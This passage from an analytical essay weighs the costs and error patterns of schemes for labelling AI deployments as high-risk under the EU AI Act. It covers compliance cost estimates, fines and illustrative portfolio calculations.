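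The rule requires putting a price on harm, which is hard when a patient has lost an informed choice. But a regulator can also work backwards from the rule to find how large the harm must be to justify the safeguards. If it thinks $p$ is 5%, the safeguards are worthwhile when they would prevent more than €600,000 of harm, and people who can't agree on an exact value may still agree that it exceeds €600,000. Levy and Perl would avoid explicit prices by having a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure before anyone tests the system. That gives the value judgement to the right body, though an authority that accepts one failure in 100,000 instead of one in a million has still implicitly decided how much safety is worth.

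### What needless safeguards cost

Estimates of what a high-risk label costs under the EU AI Act differ by a factor of more than 20. The lowest is €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which Mills attributes to the European Commission without naming the document. Mills explains that this range applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that others would cost more.

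The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a company with 50 employees. The figures come from research that supported the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, gives a further cost of up to €150,000 for each later year, and cites studies that put the initial cost at €600,000 including certification and staff. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry view, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year.

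Much of the gap seems to come from the quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it develops and monitors its products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller's study of the Act's costs for the Center for Data Innovation included the expense of setting up such a system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left this expense out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one.

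Both could be right about different companies. A manufacturer of heart monitors has had a quality system for years, while a new company that sells hiring software probably hasn't. Article 17 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), helps the manufacturer by letting it add the AI requirements to the quality system it already runs under another EU law.

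Under the break-even rule, safeguards that would prevent €300,000 of harm are therefore worthwhile from a probability of 10% for a company that pays €30,000 for them, but only from 72% for one that pays €216,000, even though the person whom the system might harm is in the same danger. A regulator could reasonably respond by subsidising small companies' compliance instead of giving them lower labels, especially since a company can reuse its quality system for later products.

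The total cost also depends on how many systems get the label. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the Center for Data Innovation had reached a total of more than €30 billion by applying the costs to all AI investment. CEPS had assumed only 10% of systems would bear them.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still uses 10%, the midpoint of a range from 5% to 15%. It repeats the 2021 estimate that high-risk rules would cost providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It also estimates that up to 7,425 companies might have to register high-risk systems. Dividing the combined costs by that number gives about €27,000 to €81,000 per company, which is closer to Mills's figure than to the industry's. This is only a rough check, because the cost estimates and the company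 estimate were made years apart.

Delay also costs money. Suppose an assistant would save 100 hours of staff time a month, valued at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. If compliance delays the assistant by six months, the company loses €24,000, about as much as the lowest estimate of the compliance cost.

Medical device regulation offers a precedent for over-classification. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) concludes that the EU's 2017 device rules raised safety standards, but their burdens reduced the availability of devices and affected patient care. The Commission has proposed lower classes for some software whose risk lies mainly in the information it provides. It expects this to save money and bring products to patients sooner, but says it can't reliably quantify the savings. If regulators can't reliably quantify the cost of over-classification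 after years of experience with medical devices, estimates for AI deserve some scepticism.

### What a company pays for a label that is too low

According to the European Commission, market surveillance authorities can use Article 80 of the AI Act to re-examine exempted systems and order corrections, and can fine providers for deliberate misclassification. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99 sets the limit at the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

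A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it when told to may pay little more than the cost of complying late. That gives providers a reason to choose the lower-risk label when the rules are unclear.

Deliberate misclassification can be profitable for a small company. If its turnover is €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000. If skipping the safeguards saves €30,000, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of the maximum fine exceeds 50%. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, so the same saving is outweighed once the chance exceeds 0.1%. An order to withdraw the product may deter a start-up more than the fine.

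Misclassification may have become harder to detect. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promotes, explains that since the July amendment, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for exempting a system. Authorities can still ask for those reasons, but a competitor or journalist can't check them in the public register.

Legislators were right to keep the register, because it costs very little. In the working document accompanying the proposal to abolish registration for exempt systems, the European Commission estimated that registering takes a company two and a half hours, or €100 of staff time. Abolishing registration for these systems would have saved at most €148,500 a year across the EU. If the register helped prevent €300,000 of harm once every two years, it would pay for itself.

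A larger gap is that these fines punish departures from the law's own labels, which may not match the stakes. The importer's consent text isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so its low label is legally correct and Article 80 gives nobody a reason to question it. (Customs and sanctions law have their own penalties, which apply whatever the AI label is.)

Fines also don't compensate the people harmed. To recover a loss, they have to notice it, connect it to the AI system and usually go to court. A patient in a clinical trial may never learn that the consent form omitted a side effect. Most of the people with false terrorist alerts in the TransUnion case could not recover damages in federal court. Uncompensated losses fall on the patient or applicant, and partly on whoever pays for their care or support.

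A company's break-even point can therefore be far from society's. Suppose the importer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm its consent texts cause. Its share of the €300,000 is then €30,000, which is what the safeguards cost, so it has no financial reason to buy them even if it is certain the stakes are high.

### One portfolio under five schemes

Suppose a regulator has to label 1,000 deployments, of which 100 have high stakes. Safeguards cost €30,000 a year for each deployment labelled high. All the numbers in the next two tables are illustrative.

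| Scheme | High-stakes deployments with a low label (of 100) | Low-stakes deployments with a high label (of 900) | Cost of labelling each deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use | 40 | 60 | €200 |
| Role | 50 | 180 | €100 |
| Task | 30 | 90 | €500 |
| Model | 40 | 540 | None |
| System | 20 | 45 | €3,000 |

Here, half of the 120 deployments on the legal list have high stakes. Licensed work includes half of the dangerous deployments and many harmless ones. Task names predict the stakes somewhat better. Under the model scheme, 60% of deployments run on a model above the threshold, and the share is the same for high and low stakes. Assessors who examine whole systems do best, but they still miss a fifth of the dangerous deployments, and each assessment takes days.

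The next table shows the total yearly cost of wrong labels and the labelling itself, in millions of euros. Each column assumes a different amount of preventable harm per high-stakes deployment.

| Scheme | €60,000 | €300,000 | €3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use | 3.2 | 12.8 | 120.8 |
| Role | 7.0 | 19.0 | 154.0 |
| Task | 4.1 | 11.3 | 92.3 |
| Model | 17.4 | 27.0 | 135.0 |
| System | 5.0 | 9.8 | 63.8 |
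| Low label for everything | 3.0 | 27.0 | 297.0 |
| High label for everything | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

At €300,000, system labels are the cheapest. But if less skilled assessors miss 30 of the high-stakes deployments instead of 20, the total cost rises to about €12.5 million, more than for task labels. Task labels are also cheaper if a system assessment costs more than €4,550.

When less harm is at stake, the list costs less than the other four schemes because it is cheap to apply and produces few needless labels, though giving everything a low label costs slightly less still. When the harm is €3 million, the break-even probability is 1%, and requiring safeguards everywhere costs less than half as much as the best scheme. If failures are that costly and safeguards that cheap, a regulator shouldn't spend time classifying deployments.

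The result also depends on who pays for the safeguards. If they cost €216,000 each (the lowest estimate for a 50-person company starting from scratch) and would prevent €300,000 of harm, labelling everything low-risk costs €8.4 million, compared with €14.4 million for the best of the five schemes.

The model scheme costs €300,000, which is no better than giving every deployment the same label. This result follows from the assumption that a model's size is unrelated to the stakes of office work, and it is a little unfair to laws aimed at weapons and cyberattacks. Those laws also put duties on the developer, who pays once, instead of on every customer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated from a draft of the Act that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a large model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for a model that cost €100 million.

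Developer testing could therefore be a good addition to another scheme. Suppose a developer spends €1 million to make its model less likely to leave out warnings and side effects, and this prevents a tenth of the €300,000 of yearly harm at each of the 100 high-stakes deployments. The saving is €3 million a year from this portfolio alone.

These totals treat every high-stakes deployment as equally harmful, so they would not show whether a scheme tends to miss the worst cases. A regulator who doesn't want to put a price on serious injuries could ignore the totals and limit how many high-stakes deployments a scheme may miss. This is close to the severity-first method that Gasiola and colleagues suggest.

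### How each scheme's errors spread

**Model labels** can be wrong for every deployment at once. Suppose each of the 100 high-stakes deployments has a 5% chance of wrongly getting a low label. If assessors label them separately and make independent mistakes, they will miss five on average, and the chance of missing more than ten is only about 1%. If all 100 inherit a single model's label, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance of missing all of them, at a cost of €27 million. The average-cost formula gives the same result in both cases, although most people would consider the second more dangerous. However, a shared label is easier to fix, since correcting it once corrects it for all 100 deployments.

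Companies could recreate this problem under any scheme by using the same AI model to label their deployments, because its mistakes would then affect all of them.

When a **task label** is wrong, the damage depends on how often the task is done. Suppose one AI-drafted consent text in 1,000 omits a serious side effect. The importer writes 120 such texts a year, so it should expect one omission about every eight years. A hospital group that writes 120,000 a year should expect 120 omissions a year. Both would find the same task on the list, but a wrong label that the importer could tolerate could be disastrous for the hospital group.

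If a **list of uses** omits a use it should cover, every deployment of that use lacks safeguards until someone amends the law. In the portfolio, the 40 dangerous deployments that the list doesn't cover cost €10.8 million a year. A gap can also limit the evidence for amending the list. Article 17 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's version of the text, requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for monitoring their products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Providers of unlisted systems don't have these duties, so the European Commission is likely to hear least about the uses it most needs to consider adding.

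An **occupation label** can overstate the risk of some tasks in a job and understate the risk of others. A therapist books appointments and also assesses suicide risk, so any single label will be wrong for some of the work, however accurate the assessors are.

**System labels** may be right when someone assigns them and wrong a few months later. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that plans employees' shifts. It may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but become high-risk if it starts to use employees' characteristics. If a system has a 3% chance each month of a change that affects its label, the chance of at least one such change within a year is

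$$1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 31\%.$$

Reassessing after every change can cost more than the original misclassification. According to the European Commission, the outside bodies that check medical devices charge about €17,500 to review a change to a manufacturer's quality system and €52,500 to review a change to a device's technical documentation. To reduce these costs, the Commission has proposed letting a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance on a range of changes that need no further approval. It estimates that this would save €477.6 million a year.

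The same idea would suit AI systems. A vendor might agree in advance that it can improve its shift planner's forecasts of customer numbers, but must ask for a new label before adding any data about employees. This would work less well for general-purpose agents, because all the changes that matter are hard to list in advance.

### Combining schemes

A regulator can get most of the benefit of system labels for less money by fully assessing only the deployments that might be dangerous. A quick form could ask whether an error might make someone outside the company lose their health, livelihood or legal rights, and whether a repeated error could cost the company more than, say, €100,000. A "yes" to either question would lead to a full assessment. The first question would catch the importer's consent texts, and the second would catch its $3 million a year of clamps.

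Suppose this first sort costs €200 per deployment and sends 295 of the 1,000 for full assessment, including 95 of the 100 with high stakes. Assessors then recognise 80% of those 95 and wrongly label 5% of the other 200 as high-stakes. The combined scheme misses 24 high-stakes deployments and imposes needless safeguards on 10 others. It costs €7.9 million, compared with €9.8 million for assessing every system. Assessing every system would be cheaper if each high-stakes deployment could cause €3 million of preventable harm, because the first sort fails to send five of them for assessment.

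The first sort has to be broad. If the regulator used the narrow legal list for it, only 120 deployments would get a full assessment. The assessors would never see 40 of the dangerous deployments and would miss 12 of the 60 they did see. The total cost would be about €14.7 million, which is more than using the list alone would cost.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act starts with a closed list of high-risk uses and then offers exemptions, which can only lower the label of a listed use. The exemptions can correct over-classification, but they can't add a dangerous use that the list left out.

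The full assessment should also focus on stakes rather than on estimating rare error rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one consent text in 100,000 omits a serious side effect, a company would need about 300,000 tests with no such omission. At ten minutes per text, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them. Even then, the test texts might not resemble the real ones. Levy and Perl cite research in which slight changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

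Regulators should also check some of the deployments that the first sort rejected. Suppose they assess a random 5% of the 705, which is about 35 deployments and costs roughly €105,000. For each of the five dangerous ones, the chance that assessors both select it and recognise it is 4%, so the expected saving is only €54,000. But if all five involve the same overlooked use, finding one lets the regulator correct the form and catch the others. The chance of finding at least one is

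$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 18\%,$$

which makes the expected saving about €250,000. Random checks are therefore worth paying for if the regulator uses them to improve the form.

EU medical regulation may be moving the other way. The European Commission has proposed ending routine yearly reviews of sampled device files and examining them only when something suggests a problem, a change it estimates would save €1.1 billion a year. This makes sense for products whose failures people notice and report, but it would be a poor model for AI that writes consent forms or screens names against sanctions lists, because the worst errors there may never lead to a complaint.
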